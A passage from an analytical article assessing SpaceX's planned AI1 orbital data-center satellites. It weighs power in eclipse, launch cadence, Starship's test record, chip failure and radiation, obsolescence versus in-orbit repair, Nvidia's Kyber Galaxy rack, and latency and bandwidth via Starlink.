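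SpaceX could use batteries to keep the chips running through these eclipses, but they would add 16% to the satellite's mass for only 4% more computing. Running 120 kW for 21 minutes takes 41 kWh. Ordinary lithium-ion batteries store about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so they would weigh about 345 kg if the satellite used only 60% of their capacity each time to make them last longer. It makes more sense to pause the chips and pass the requests to another satellite. Satellites that cross the equator northward at 6 p.m. have their eclipses around June, and those that cross northward at 6 a.m. have them around December, so a fleet split evenly between the two would always have half its satellites in full sunlight.

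The half of SpaceX's sample layout that flies in orbits tilted about 30 degrees is a different matter. At 686 km, the lowest altitude in the layout, a satellite on such an orbit spends 24 to 35 minutes of every 98-minute circuit in shadow, whatever the season. That is about a third of its time. SpaceX could deal with this in three ways:

- **Pause in the dark.** If the chips run at 120 kW in sunlight and stop in shadow, their average over the day falls to about 79 kW.
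- **Share out the same sunlight.** With enough batteries but no more solar panels, AI1's array could support about 93 kW around the clock during the longest eclipses.
- **Keep the full 120 kW.** The array would have to grow by about 30%, and the batteries would have to supply 71 kWh on each circuit. They would go through more than 5,000 cycles a year, so the satellite could safely draw them down by perhaps a third each time. They would then weigh about a ton.

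The last option would raise the satellite's mass to about 3.4 tons and cut its average computing power per ton by more than a third. SpaceX has to pay for every launch, so it would probably accept the lower output instead. It filed the sample layout before it showed AI1, so it may intend a different satellite for these orbits. But if it fills half the constellation with AI1s that pause in the dark, a million satellites would average about 100 GW rather than 120.

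### Why AI1 needs no assembly in orbit

Some objections to orbital data centers assume a single enormous structure. The 200,000-square-meter radiator in Tokos's commentary would not fit in any rocket, so astronauts or robots would have to assemble it in space. The International Space Station, which is far smaller, took more than 40 assembly flights.

AI1 avoids this problem because it leaves the rocket as a complete satellite and unfolds. A larger data center just requires more satellites. Turyshev also models orbital computing as a fleet of separate units, with no crew to assemble or service them. A one-gigawatt fleet would need 10,000 units of 100 kW, and losing one would remove 0.01% of its capacity. Losing a 10 MW unit would remove 1%.

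Each AI1 needs its own thrusters, flight computer, laser links and frame, which account for about 13% of its mass in the budget above. A bigger satellite would spread that weight over more chips. It might not need assembly in orbit either, since the 16 MW satellite that Gaalema and colleagues propose would unroll to 2.2 km long after a single launch. Nobody has unrolled anything close to that size in space, so AI1's 70-meter wingspan is a much safer choice.

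Each AI1 still has to unfold without help. If one in a hundred failed to open its wings or radiator, SpaceX would lose about one satellite for every two full Starship loads. That loss would be less acceptable than it would be for a cheap satellite, because each AI1 carries a full rack of expensive processors.

### From tons to launches

Starship is supposed to carry about 100 tons, which is enough for at most 46 AI1s at 2.14 tons each. Together, they would have 6.9 MW of computing power at peak, or 5.5 MW on average.

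Volume may limit the load before weight does. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Starlink V3's folded arrays hold 15 kW per cubic meter. At that density, AI1's array would fill 10 cubic meters, and 46 arrays would take up nearly half of the roughly 1,000 cubic meters of cargo space that SpaceX has advertised for Starship. The computers, folded radiators and gaps would have to fit in the rest. Roll-out arrays like those on the space station are more compact, so the fit looks tight but possible.

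The figure of 46 satellites is an upper limit, because AI1's near-polar orbit reduces the load further. A rocket flying to that orbit loses the push from Earth's rotation that it would get by flying east. In mid-2026 Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket, typically carried 29 Starlink satellites from Florida but 24 from California, where many launches go to steeper orbits. Starship could lose a larger share of its payload, since its heavy upper stage has to reach orbit too.

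SpaceX aims to add 100 GW of computing in orbit every year. The number of launches this would take depends almost entirely on power per ton.

| Satellite | Computing per 100 tons | Launches for 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| At 100 kW per ton, roughly the integrated-panel design | 10 MW | 10,000 |
| AI1, counting peak power | 7.0 MW | 14,300 |
| AI1, counting average power | 5.6 MW | 17,900 |
| AI1 with today's rack and a station-type array, at peak | 3.4 MW | 30,000 |
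| Turyshev's range | 1.7–2.9 MW | 34,000–59,000 |

At 14,300 launches a year, a Starship would launch every 37 minutes. The satellites would weigh 1.43 million tons. On the August call, Musk said that SpaceX was lifting roughly 2,500 tons a year with Falcon rockets and that the rest of the world was lifting about 300. He wants Starship to lift "well over 1 million tons" a year and eventually perhaps 10 million. One million tons would provide 100 GW only at 100 kW per ton, so the 100 GW goal requires satellites that weigh considerably less per kilowatt than AI1.

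On the same call, finance chief Bret Johnsen spoke of building up to "thousands of Starship launches per year". Taken literally, that also falls short, because 3,000 launches would carry about 21 GW of AI1s. Musk has elsewhere set a target of 10,000 launches a year by 2030, according to Wall (2026) in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*. But AI1s would have to share those flights with other cargo, including a planned network of 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites.

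US agencies have cleared far fewer launches. Their environmental reviews allow up to 25 Starship launches a year from SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas, 44 from pad 39A at the Kennedy Space Center and 76 from pad 37 at Cape Canaveral, or 145 in all. If all of them carried full loads of AI1s, SpaceX could add about 1 GW a year, a hundredth of its goal. Regulators have raised SpaceX's limits before, and it can apply for more launches, but a hundredfold increase would need many more pads and would affect airspace and neighbors on a scale that no agency has considered.

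Launches would continue after the constellation was complete. If each satellite lasted five years, a constellation of one million would need 200,000 replacements a year, requiring more than 4,300 Starship flights. Musk's long-term answer, which does not apply to AI1, is to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launch them with an electric accelerator. He conceded on the call that this "sounds totally nuts", but the idea has some logic because solar panels and radiators make up about half of AI1's mass in the lighter budget.

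### Starship's record so far

Starship had made 15 test flights by early December 2026, and the last four went well enough that the rocket itself is a much weaker objection than it was in the spring. The current model, Version 3, first flew on 22 May. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and others failed to run properly on the way back (Spaceflight Now, *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch*, 2026). On the next flight, in late July, the ship released 20 Starlink V3 satellites, but the booster's landing burn seems to have failed, and the booster exploded when it hit the water (Cameron and Kovac, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, 2026).

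Starship first reached orbit on 28 September. It came down in the Pacific north of Hawaii after three hours, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026). Flight 15 followed on 13 November. The upper stage returned to Texas after 22.5 hours, and the launch tower's arms caught it in SpaceX's first attempt to catch an upper stage. SpaceX had also planned to catch the booster, as it had on three earlier flights, but the booster diverted to the sea after a low-fuel alarm.

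The catch matters for AI1 because SpaceX could not build a new upper stage for each of 14,300 launches a year. SpaceX must also prepare the stages it catches to fly again. Wall notes that it has reflown boosters only twice and has not shown that it can turn either stage around quickly. At 14,300 launches a year, SpaceX would launch about 39 ships a day. If each ship spent about a day in space, as on Flight 15, and flew again at once, SpaceX would need about 40 ships. If each ship launched once a week, it would need about 275.

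Starship's last four flights came seven to ten weeks apart. In August, Musk expected at least one flight a day within about a year, roughly a fiftyfold increase. Even one flight a day would carry only about 2.5 GW of AI1s a year. A few gigawatts a year would still be a large business and is a more realistic test of Starship than the 100 GW goal.

### Satellites and chips by the hundred thousand

To add 100 GW a year, SpaceX would also have to build about 667,000 AI1s a year, or more than 1,800 a day. At the end of June, after seven years of launches, it had roughly 10,200 working Starlink satellites in orbit. Gigasat, its planned satellite factory, would have to build that many AI1s every six days. Car factories work at such rates, so the number alone doesn't make the goal absurd. But a car maker can repair a faulty car after the sale, while SpaceX would have to find every leaking joint and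 stuck hinge before launch.

Those satellites would need 48 million processors a year if each carried 72. SpaceX's AI computing on the ground totaled 1.4 GW at the end of June. The company expected to pass 2 GW by the end of 2026 and said it would be closer to 10 GW than to 5 by the end of 2027. Each year, the orbital plan calls for about 50 times the capacity SpaceX expected to have on the ground at the end of 2026.

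Musk named memory chips as the current limit. By his estimate, their output grows by about 20% a year while demand grows by 200% or more. This undercuts the case for orbital data centers, at least for now, because that case depends on electricity being scarcer than chips. Musk also told analysts that SpaceX wanted "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment" on the ground than it had processors to use it. The company aims to have 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, and Musk thought that about 15 GW was likely. If SpaceX gets close to that, it will have spare electricity on the ground and a shortage of chips, so it could run on the ground any rack that it sends into orbit.

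The balance could change in the 2030s if chip production catches up and grid connections do not. Chip supply also wouldn't limit a small initial deployment. The 145 launches a year that agencies have cleared would carry about 6,700 AI1s with 480,000 processors in total, a manageable number for a company that expects to add several gigawatts of capacity on the ground in 2027.

SpaceX is also counting on its Terafab semiconductor project, but it said little about the project's progress on the August call. Musk said that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia's hardware, and Terafab came up only when an analyst asked what it would cost. Johnsen described the company's general approach to spending but gave no budget or date for the factory.

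## Chip failures, radiation and obsolescence without repair

When a processor fails in a data center on the ground, a technician replaces it with a spare and returns it to the manufacturer. Nobody will do that for an AI1. Its chips can break for the same reasons as chips on the ground, and radiation can also wear them out or corrupt their results. Even chips that still work perfectly can become a poor use of a satellite as newer ones appear. These losses differ greatly in size, and a remedy for one does little for the others, though critics tend to group them all under maintenance.

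### How 72 processors dwindle

AI processors fail more often than most electronics because they run hot and near full load for months. In 2024, Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the memory stacked beside them interrupted it another 72 times. That is equivalent to about 9 faults a year for every 100 processors.

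Some of those processors presumably worked again after a reset, so 9% a year is probably somewhat high for permanent failures, but it is still a reasonable assumption for a worked example. If 9% of AI1's surviving processors fail each year, 72 × 0.91ᵗ are left after t years. The original 72 fall to 66 after one year, 54 after three and 45 after five, with an average of about 57 over the five years. The number would vary by chance from satellite to satellite, but most would have between 37 and 53 working processors after five years.

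This assumes that a failed processor doesn't disable any others. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes the computer that Nvidia and SpaceX have designed for these satellites. The computer holds 72 processors, four in each of 18 flat modules called compute blades. If one dead processor disabled its whole blade, fewer than three blades would still work after five years.

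| Processors that fail each year | Left after five years if each fails alone | Left if one fault disables a blade of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65 | 48 |
| 5% | 56 | 26 |
| 9% | 45 | 11 |
| 15% | 32 | 3 |

At a 9% failure rate, keeping the other three processors on a blade running after one dies would quadruple the number still working at the end. Whether they can keep running depends on factors such as whether the four share a power converter and whether the software can restart a blade with one processor missing.

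The effect of processor failures also depends on the size of the customers' models, because operators split a large model across several processors that must all work at once. An AI1 could hold nine copies of a model that needs eight processors, and after five years it would still have room for five. A model that needs 64 would run for about 15 months before the expected number of working processors fell below 64. One that needs all 72 would stop at the first failure, after 54 days on average. Software can often rearrange a model over fewer processors if they have enough memory between them, but the model then answers more slowly.

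SpaceX could launch spare processors, but it would need many of them, and they are expensive. To have 72 working after five years at a 9% annual failure rate, it would have to launch about 115, or somewhat fewer if the spares stayed switched off and aged more slowly.

But AI1 has something like spare processors because it is short of power. If each processor uses 1,800 watts and its share of the other electronics uses another 300, AI1's average of 120 kW can run only 57 processors at full speed. With all 72 working, each has to run more slowly, and when one fails, the others can use its electricity. In the simplest version of this calculation, AI1 loses no output until the 16th failure, about two and a half years after launch, and delivers 94% of its possible output over five years. The true figure would be lower because 72 processors running below full speed do more work per watt than 57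 at full speed. Even so, ordinary chip failure should reduce AI1's output less than the fall from 72 to 45 working processors suggests.

Failures won't be spread evenly over time, because electronics tend to fail early, from manufacturing defects, or late, from wear. SpaceX can catch many of the early failures by running each computer hard for some weeks before launch. In orbit, temperature swings will add wear. If AI1 pauses its chips whenever it enters Earth's shadow, they will cool and warm again each time, which strains the solder joints. This would add about 1,300 temperature cycles a year in the dawn-dusk orbit, and more than 5,000 in the orbits tilted about 30 degrees that hold half of SpaceX's sample constellation. SpaceX could limit the damage by keeping the coolant warm during each pause.

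### Faults that stop the whole satellite

When one of AI1's 72 processors fails, the satellite loses 1/72 of its computing capacity. The failure of a pump, the main power converter or the flight computer affects all 72 processors and can end the satellite's working life, as can a coolant leak.

The usual protection against pump failure is to carry two pumps. If a pump has a 5% chance of failing each year, a satellite with a single pump has a 23% chance of losing it within five years. With two pumps, either of which can move enough coolant, the chance of losing both is about 5%. But that assumes the pumps fail independently. A bad batch of seals, a software error or metal particles in a shared coolant loop could stop both, and the same fault could appear in hundreds of satellites from the same production run.

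The connections between processors are a less obvious weak point. Nvidia's ground racks link every processor to every switch, so losing one of nine switch blades slows traffic between processors without disconnecting any of them. The orbital computer also has nine switch blades. GeekRadar reports that a board called a midplane joins them to the compute blades without internal cables. This removes thousands of connections that could shake loose during launch, but every processor then depends on the midplane.

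*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a companion to the study of heat and mass, sets a target of no more than 1 to 3% of 100 kW units failing completely each year. AI1 is close to that size. At those rates, a gigawatt of AI1s would lose about 400 to 1,160 of its 8,333 satellites in five years. A first-generation satellite could easily miss these design targets.

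### Accumulated dose and sudden errors

Earth's magnetic field shields satellites at 600 km from much of the radiation in space. AI1 would lose some of that protection on every orbit because it passes near the poles, where the field lets in more particles from the sun and the galaxy. It would also regularly cross the South Atlantic Anomaly, where Earth's inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground.

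Some radiation damage builds up slowly. Passing particles leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, which changes the voltage at which its transistors switch and lets more current leak through them. Engineers measure the total absorbed dose in rads, with one rad equal to 0.01 joules per kilogram. A few millimeters of aluminum stop most of the electrons, but fast protons get through.

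A single particle can also do immediate harm. It may flip a bit in memory, which engineers call a single-event upset. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the chip repair a single flip and usually detect a double one. A flip in the processor's arithmetic circuits is more troublesome because it may change an answer without warning. The worst case is a latch-up, in which the particle opens a path for a large current. The chip then burns out unless something cuts the power in time.

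These errors matter more for training than for inference. Suppose each processor had one uncorrected error a year. An AI1 would have one about every five days, and in most cases it could run the request again. A training run on 10,000 processors would have one about every 53 minutes, and each error could force all the processors back to the last saved copy of the model. This gives SpaceX another reason to start with inference.

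### Two beam tests and one H100 in orbit

The most relevant published radiation test comes from Google, which plans its own AI satellites under the name Project Suncatcher. In November 2025, Google reported running AI workloads on Trillium, the sixth generation of its TPU, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's, in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons. The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads. Google expected a shielded chip to absorb about 750 rads during a five-year mission. One chip absorbed 20 times that, 15,000 rads, with no permanent failure that the researchers could attribute to accumulated dose.

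The total-dose objection looks weak for AI1, at least at 600 km and behind similar shielding. It is stronger at higher altitudes, because the dose rises steeply as satellites climb into the inner belt. SpaceX's license application covers altitudes up to 2,000 km, and operating at 1,400 km to avoid eclipses would expose AI1 to much more radiation.

Google's results are less conclusive about sudden errors. Its researchers thought the error rate was probably acceptable for inference, but said the effect on training needed further study. The tests also used protons, which make up only part of the radiation in orbit. Cosmic rays include heavy ions, such as iron nuclei, which deposit far more energy along their path and are more likely to cause latch-up.

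According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*, researchers from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center worked with the European Space Agency to test two of Nvidia's small Jetson modules with heavy ions at the GANIL accelerator in France. The Orin NX's built-in protection corrected about 80% of the events, and the researchers saw no destructive latch-up. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, takes this as evidence that radiation has become a manageable engineering problem. The result is encouraging, but about a fifth of the events went uncorrected. The Orin NX also draws only a few tens of watts, while a Rubin processor contains 336 billion transistors and runs at up to 1,800 watts.

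Starcloud's H100, launched on the satellite Starcloud-1 in November 2025, is the only chip of AI1's general class with a public record in orbit. It has run a Google model, a version of Gemini according to Particle News, but this is very little evidence of how often such processors fail. Even a full year without a fault would barely help distinguish a 9% annual failure rate from a 30% one, since the chance of such a year would be 91% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher.

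Neither Google's beam test nor Starcloud's single processor could show whether the other parts of a full rack would survive five years of service. These parts include the switches, the links between 72 processors and the power converters, whose high-voltage transistors can burn out when a heavy ion strikes them. Starcloud-2, planned for 2027, is supposed to test several processors working together.

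A small batch of AI1s would provide much better data than any of these. Of the 720 processors on ten satellites, about 65 would fail in one year at a 9% annual rate and about 36 at a 5% rate, a difference too large to attribute to chance. SpaceX could measure the failure rate fairly cheaply before it built thousands of satellites, if it waited for the results.

### Old chips on a working satellite

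Even a processor that never fails loses value as newer ones outperform it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 10 quadrillion for its predecessor. Rubin also uses more electricity, so the gain per watt is closer to threefold. These are peak figures, and real workloads improve by less. Still, an AI1 launched just before such a change would soon compete with much better hardware.

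If new chips do twice as much work per watt every two years and the price of computing halves over the same period, an hour on one of AI1's original processors would sell for 18% of its initial price after five years, and for 48% on average over those years. Adding the 9% failure rate, with no allowance for shared power, lowers the satellite's average income from 48% to 40% of its starting level. Under these assumptions, obsolescence reduces AI1's income far more than chip failures do. Prices may fall more slowly if demand continues to exceed the supply of chips, as Musk expects.

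Racks on the ground become obsolete too. Cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and the expert Scientific American interviewed gave the same interval for replacing chips in orbit. Some operators may replace AI chips after three or four years, especially where electricity is scarce and a newer rack would earn more from the same supply. Starlink satellites last about five years. If AI1 does too, its chips and solar wings would need replacing at roughly the same time, and SpaceX would lose little by being unable to swap the chips earlier.

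AI1 even has an advantage with old chips. On the ground, an aging rack takes power that a new one could use. In orbit, the old processors have their own solar array, which can't power anything else, so running them costs almost nothing. An AI1 is worth running as long as its revenue covers its data links and monitoring staff.

Replacing chips puts orbital data centers at a disadvantage. On the ground, a building, its grid connection and its cooling system can serve several generations of chips, whereas SpaceX would have to launch a new solar array, radiator and set of thrusters each time. In a mass budget that meets SpaceX's target of 70 kW per ton, the computer makes up roughly a third of the satellite's mass, so about two-thirds of the mass of every replacement launch would be supporting equipment, which a ground operator can keep using.

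### What a repair service would need

The alternative is to repair and upgrade satellites in orbit. Turyshev compares five ways of running an orbital data center: no servicing, robots only, occasional human visits, regular crewed campaigns, and a permanent crew. Turyshev assumes that the data center exists, but not that it can compete with computing on the ground.

The reference design delivers 1 MW from ten 100 kW units, with an eleventh in reserve. Each unit holds twenty 5 kW cartridges that a robot can replace, and the cluster carries its own spare parts. Turyshev estimates that the cluster would need about 70 repairs a year. Planned upgrades would add 323 to 349 jobs, for components that last 3 to 15 years. More than 80% of the work would therefore be replacing parts that still function, which fits the finding that obsolescence costs more than failure.

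Robots would spend 560 to 700 hours a year on these jobs, which one machine could easily handle. Reliability is the harder requirement. Turyshev wants no more than one job in a thousand to need outside help after the robot has retried, changed tools or handed over to another robot, and aims for one in ten thousand at large scale. A gigawatt would involve about 400,000 jobs a year, so even the stricter standard would leave about 40 that need outside help. Sending people becomes worthwhile only for large installations, with emergency visits at tens of megawatts, regular campaigns at tens to hundreds, and permanent staff from several hundred megawatts upward.

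Turyshev measures the benefit of repair by multiplying the computing power each fault removes by how long the fault lasts. If a robot replaces a failed cartridge within a month, the cluster loses at most a month of that cartridge's output. On an AI1, a processor that fails at a random point in a five-year life stays out of service for two and a half years on average, which is 30 times as long.

But the service system is heavy. Turyshev's complete design, with its robots and spares, weighs 50 to 75 kg per kilowatt, about 16 kg per kilowatt more than the same kind of data center without them. That difference is nearly as much as an entire AI1 is supposed to weigh per kilowatt of average power. The table shows that the supplies for a gigawatt are heavy too.

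| Per gigawatt and year | Turyshev's serviced cluster | AI1s replaced every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to launch | 5,300–9,000 tons | 3,600 tons |
| Starship loads at 100 tons | 53–90 | 36 |
| Jobs for robots | 393,000–419,000 | none |
| Robot working time | 560,000–700,000 hours | none |

Replacing whole satellites would thus take less launch mass than maintaining the serviced cluster. If chip failures cut AI1's average output by a fifth, SpaceX would need a quarter more satellites, raising the launch mass to about 4,500 tons a year, still below Turyshev's lowest figure. The result depends on AI1 reaching its target weight. With today's rack and a solar array like the space station's, replacement would take about 7,500 tons a year, and neither approach would have a clear advantage.

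The comparison is based on mass and leaves out the price of the processors, and an average AI1 would still have 45 working processors when it retired. It also favors Turyshev's cluster, since a robot can easily move between units that fly together. AI1s would be spread over many orbits, and turning a spacecraft's orbit by one degree takes a speed change of about 130 meters per second. Four of these turns would take more than the 500 meters per second that might last an AI1 its whole life. SpaceX's choice to replace rather than repair satellites of this size looks sensible, and the lack of a repair service is a weaker objection than it first appears.

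### Nvidia's computer for orbit

SpaceX addresses obsolescence with an interchangeable compute section, which lets it fit newer chips into later satellites without redesigning the rest. This doesn't help satellites already in orbit, but it should keep slow spacecraft development from delaying the use of newer chips. SpaceX would still have to adjust the cooling and power supply for each new chip generation.

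SpaceX's answer to the reliability objection depends mainly on Nvidia. On 24 August 2026, Nvidia (2026) confirmed SpaceX's plan to fly a version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 optimized for orbit, and listed reliability among the constraints that are "dramatically different" there. On 1 December it named this version Kyber Galaxy and said it has the same 72 Rubin processors as the ground rack, along with 36 Vera processors for general computing. In its press release, Nvidia (2026) says the two companies designed it together and other space companies will be able to build on it.

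The main published gain is in weight. Nvidia is aiming for a third of the ground rack's mass and volume, according to its technical description (2026). If the ground rack weighs about as much as the older GB200 rack, Kyber Galaxy would weigh roughly 450 kg, about 230 kg less than AI1's computer in the mass budget that reaches 70 kW per ton. SpaceX could use the difference for a heavier solar array, which would then need to produce only about 147 watts per kilogram instead of 190. Some smaller spacecraft have already flown arrays with that power-to-weight ratio, so SpaceX's weight target looks considerably more plausible than it did in August. GeekRadar rightly notes that the targets cover only the computer, and Nvidia still has to meet them.

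The published descriptions of the protections are much vaguer. Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026) quotes a Space.com report that lists advanced radiation tolerance and "single-event upset recovery", which means the computer can return to work after a particle disturbs it. How often such disturbances happen and how long each interruption lasts would matter more to a customer. Nvidia also calls the design "space-qualified", but the term has no single meaning, and Nvidia's product page gives no radiation dose, error rate or working life.

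Lockstep processing, a common protection against chip errors, would halve AI1's useful computing power if applied to a whole Kyber Galaxy. In lockstep, two chips perform the same calculation and compare the results to detect an error in either one. SiliconANGLE suggested that an earlier Nvidia module for space, presented in March, might work this way. Nvidia's advertised peak of 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 quintillion operations a second, is exactly 72 times the peak of one Rubin processor, so it includes no allowance for lockstep or for processors held in reserve.

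Nvidia is also responsible for only part of the satellite. According to its product page, its partners handle the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. SpaceX is responsible for the pumps and power supply, whose failure could end an AI1's working life. The radiation-hardened chips planned from Terafab are meant only for later satellites.

Musk wrote in a 24 August post, reproduced by KOCPC, that the optimized rack would launch "in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028". *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) still gave 2027 as the launch year on 6 December. The prototypes that Notebookcheck expected in early 2027 would therefore fly with different computers, or later than planned. On Musk's schedule, SpaceX would begin launching in quantity within about a year of the first Kyber Galaxy reaching orbit, and no Kyber Galaxy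 could complete five years there before late 2032.

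## Sending data to the ground and between satellites

Calculations show that neither distance nor link capacity rules out serving text from orbit, despite critics' claims that orbit is too far away for interactive work and that satellite links carry too little data. The links between AI1 satellites are a much tighter limit, and they largely determine which jobs each satellite can do.

### The route through Starlink

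AI1 would normally exchange data with the ground only through Starlink, using lasers between satellites and radio between Starlink and the ground. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX told the FCC that the data center satellites would rely "almost entirely on optical inter-satellite links". In its license application, quoted in the FCC's notice, SpaceX describes Starlink's laser network as "high capacity (petabit)". A petabit per second is 1,000 terabits per second, and the figure is for the whole network.

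AI1's radio would transmit at 18.3–19.3 GHz and receive at 28.6–29.1 GHz. SpaceX says it would turn on a satellite's radio only to control the satellite or troubleshoot a laser link, and only until the link recovers. One gigahertz of spectrum can carry several gigabits per second, which would be plenty for one satellite's text traffic, but thousands of satellites would have to share it. SpaceX could therefore still control an AI1 that lost its laser links, but the satellite would earn no revenue. SpaceX's Starmind page describes the laser links as "high-speed" but doesn't give their speed or the number of lasers on each satellite.

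Aiming the lasers is difficult because many Starlink satellites cross AI1's near-polar orbit at steep angles. Two satellites can pass each other at more than 10 km per second, so AI1 would have to switch its link to another satellite every few minutes. SpaceX has some experience with this, having connected its Dragon capsule to Starlink by laser during the Polaris Dawn mission in September 2024.

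### How long an answer takes

Light takes 2 milliseconds to climb 600 km, which is usually the smaller part of the trip to an AI1. In a dawn-dusk orbit, AI1s pass roughly overhead around sunrise and sunset, but at noon, when many people are working, the nearest one can be a quarter of the way around the world.

| User's location at an equinox | Distance to the nearest AI1 orbit | Round trip at the speed of light | Likely round trip |
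|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at sunrise or sunset | overhead | 4 ms | 35 ms |
| 40° north, at noon | 6,100 km | 45 ms | 90 ms |
| Equator, at noon | 11,000 km | 77 ms | 130 ms |

The last column assumes that the laser route is a third longer than the direct one and adds about 30 ms for equipment and ground networks. Most of that allowance is based on Starlink's latency figures. In mid-2025 SpaceX reported a median round trip of about 26 ms for its US customers at peak hours, of which signal travel time accounts for only about 7 ms. The testing company Ookla measured 45 ms earlier that year, and using that figure would add about 20 ms to each row.

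Commercial AI services typically take between half a second and a few seconds to begin an answer, and longer if the model reasons first, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to the user. Reaching a data center on the ground also takes time, with a round trip across the United States taking 60 to 70 ms. JLL's view that real-time computing should stay on the ground is therefore too broad, at least for chatbots.

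Delay matters more for spoken conversation, where people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. AI1 could still run a voice assistant, but the pauses would be slightly more awkward. Fast video games, industrial robots and financial trading need responses within tens of milliseconds or less, and AI1 couldn't reliably respond that quickly.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, fall in between. If an agent in orbit consulted a database on the ground 200 times, with a 100 ms delay each time, it would add 20 seconds to the task. That is tolerable if the task takes half an hour, but irritating if it should take a minute. The operator could avoid much of the delay by sending the necessary files up with the request.

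### How much data one satellite sends

A rack that produces a million tokens a second is fast by current standards. In 2025, Microsoft reported 1.1 million tokens a second from a GB300 rack running a fairly small model, and larger models run more slowly. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a million tokens a second is about 32 megabits per second (Mbit/s), roughly the same as two 4K video streams.

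Other jobs need far more, as the table shows. The table includes the overhead from AI services that send each token in a separate message, as many do, with formatting much larger than the token itself. The video upload row assumes that the model uses 300 tokens per second of video, about as many as Google's Gemini uses, so a rack that reads a million tokens a second can process about 3,300 videos at once.

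| Job | Assumption | One AI1 | 8,333 AI1s (1 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, sent compactly | 1 million tokens a second | 0.032 Gbit/s | 0.27 Tbit/s |
| Text, one message per token | 250 bytes per message | 2 Gbit/s | 17 Tbit/s |
| Generated images | 144 a second at 1 MB each | 1.2 Gbit/s | 9.6 Tbit/s |
| Generated HD video | 72 live streams at 8 Mbit/s | 0.6 Gbit/s | 4.8 Tbit/s |
| Analysis of uploaded HD video | 3,300 streams at 8 Mbit/s | 27 Gbit/s | 220 Tbit/s |

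For the same amount of computing, generating video requires less data transfer than analyzing it, because a model needs far more computing to generate a second of footage than to analyze one. Analysis also becomes manageable if a computer on the ground selects one frame per second and sends only those frames. At 50 kilobytes a frame, this cuts the traffic by a factor of 20.

Operators also have to send up new models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, occupies about 1 terabyte at one byte each. Uploading it separately to 8,333 satellites would mean sending 8.3 petabytes from the ground. A much better method would be to upload it once, which takes 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and have the satellites copy it to one another. At 200 Gbit/s each copy takes 40 seconds, and if the number of copies doubled every time, all the satellites could have the model within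 another ten minutes. Real links would be slower and the copies wouldn't double so regularly, but an update that took a day would still be acceptable.

Errors in transit are a bigger concern than how long the transfer takes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers*, warn that even slight damage to a model's parameters can make it fail or give worse answers, so operators have to check each copy before using it. They also report that China's Zhijiang Laboratory uploaded the language model Qwen3 to satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in November 2025.

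### A limit on data per kilowatt-hour

Turyshev turns the bandwidth objection into a general test. A job is feasible only if the data it exchanges with the ground, divided by the energy its computers use, stays below

Γ = (N × η × v × p × s × R) / (U × P)

R is the peak speed of one link to the ground, and N is the number of links. The next four factors reduce that speed: η accounts for technical losses, v is the share of time a ground station is in view, p is the chance of clear sky, and s is the satellite's share of a busy station's time. U × P is the computing power in use.

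In Turyshev's example, a satellite has one 200 Gbit/s laser aimed at the ground, loses 30% of its capacity to technical causes, and has a station in view a fifth of the time. Each of the four stations has clear sky half the time, so there is a 94% chance that at least one is clear. Together, these limits reduce the average speed to 26 Gbit/s. A 100 kW satellite running at 80% of capacity could then exchange up to 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, while a 1 MW satellite with the same laser could exchange only 14.8. AI1's modest size is therefore an advantage, since its limit at a steady 120 kW would be 98 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

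Compact text needs 0.12 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, about an eight-hundredth of that. Turyshev lists "strongly interactive" services among those the limit rules out, but it rules out only the ones that move a lot of data, and a chatbot moves very little. Analyzing full HD uploads would use the entire allowance.

Turyshev acknowledges that the example is generous in setting s to 1, which assumes that no other satellite uses the ground stations. If the four stations had ten receivers each and served a gigawatt of AI1s, with clouds over each site half the time, they could take in about 2.8 terabits per second, or 336 Mbit/s per satellite. That is ten times what compact text requires but just over a hundredth of the average in the example.

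AI1 would avoid some of these restrictions by using Starlink. It wouldn't have to wait for a ground station to come into view, and Starlink's radio signals pass through ordinary cloud, although heavy rain weakens them. However, AI1 would have to share the network with Starlink's internet customers.

### What Starlink can carry

SpaceX's planned V3 satellites will each provide 1 terabit per second of download capacity, ten times that of current satellites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mega IPOs on the way* (2026). At a tenth of a terabit each, the roughly 10,200 Starlink satellites working in mid-2026 would total about 1,000 terabits per second, consistent with the "petabit" in the application. Much of this capacity is unusable at any given moment because most of the satellites are over oceans or thinly populated land.

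If only a tenth of Starlink's capacity were usable, it could still carry 100 terabits per second. A million AI1s sending compact text would need 32 terabits per second. SpaceX plans to launch 60 V3 satellites at a time, and each launch would nominally add almost twice that much capacity. The bandwidth objection is therefore very weak for a text service of any size SpaceX is likely to build.

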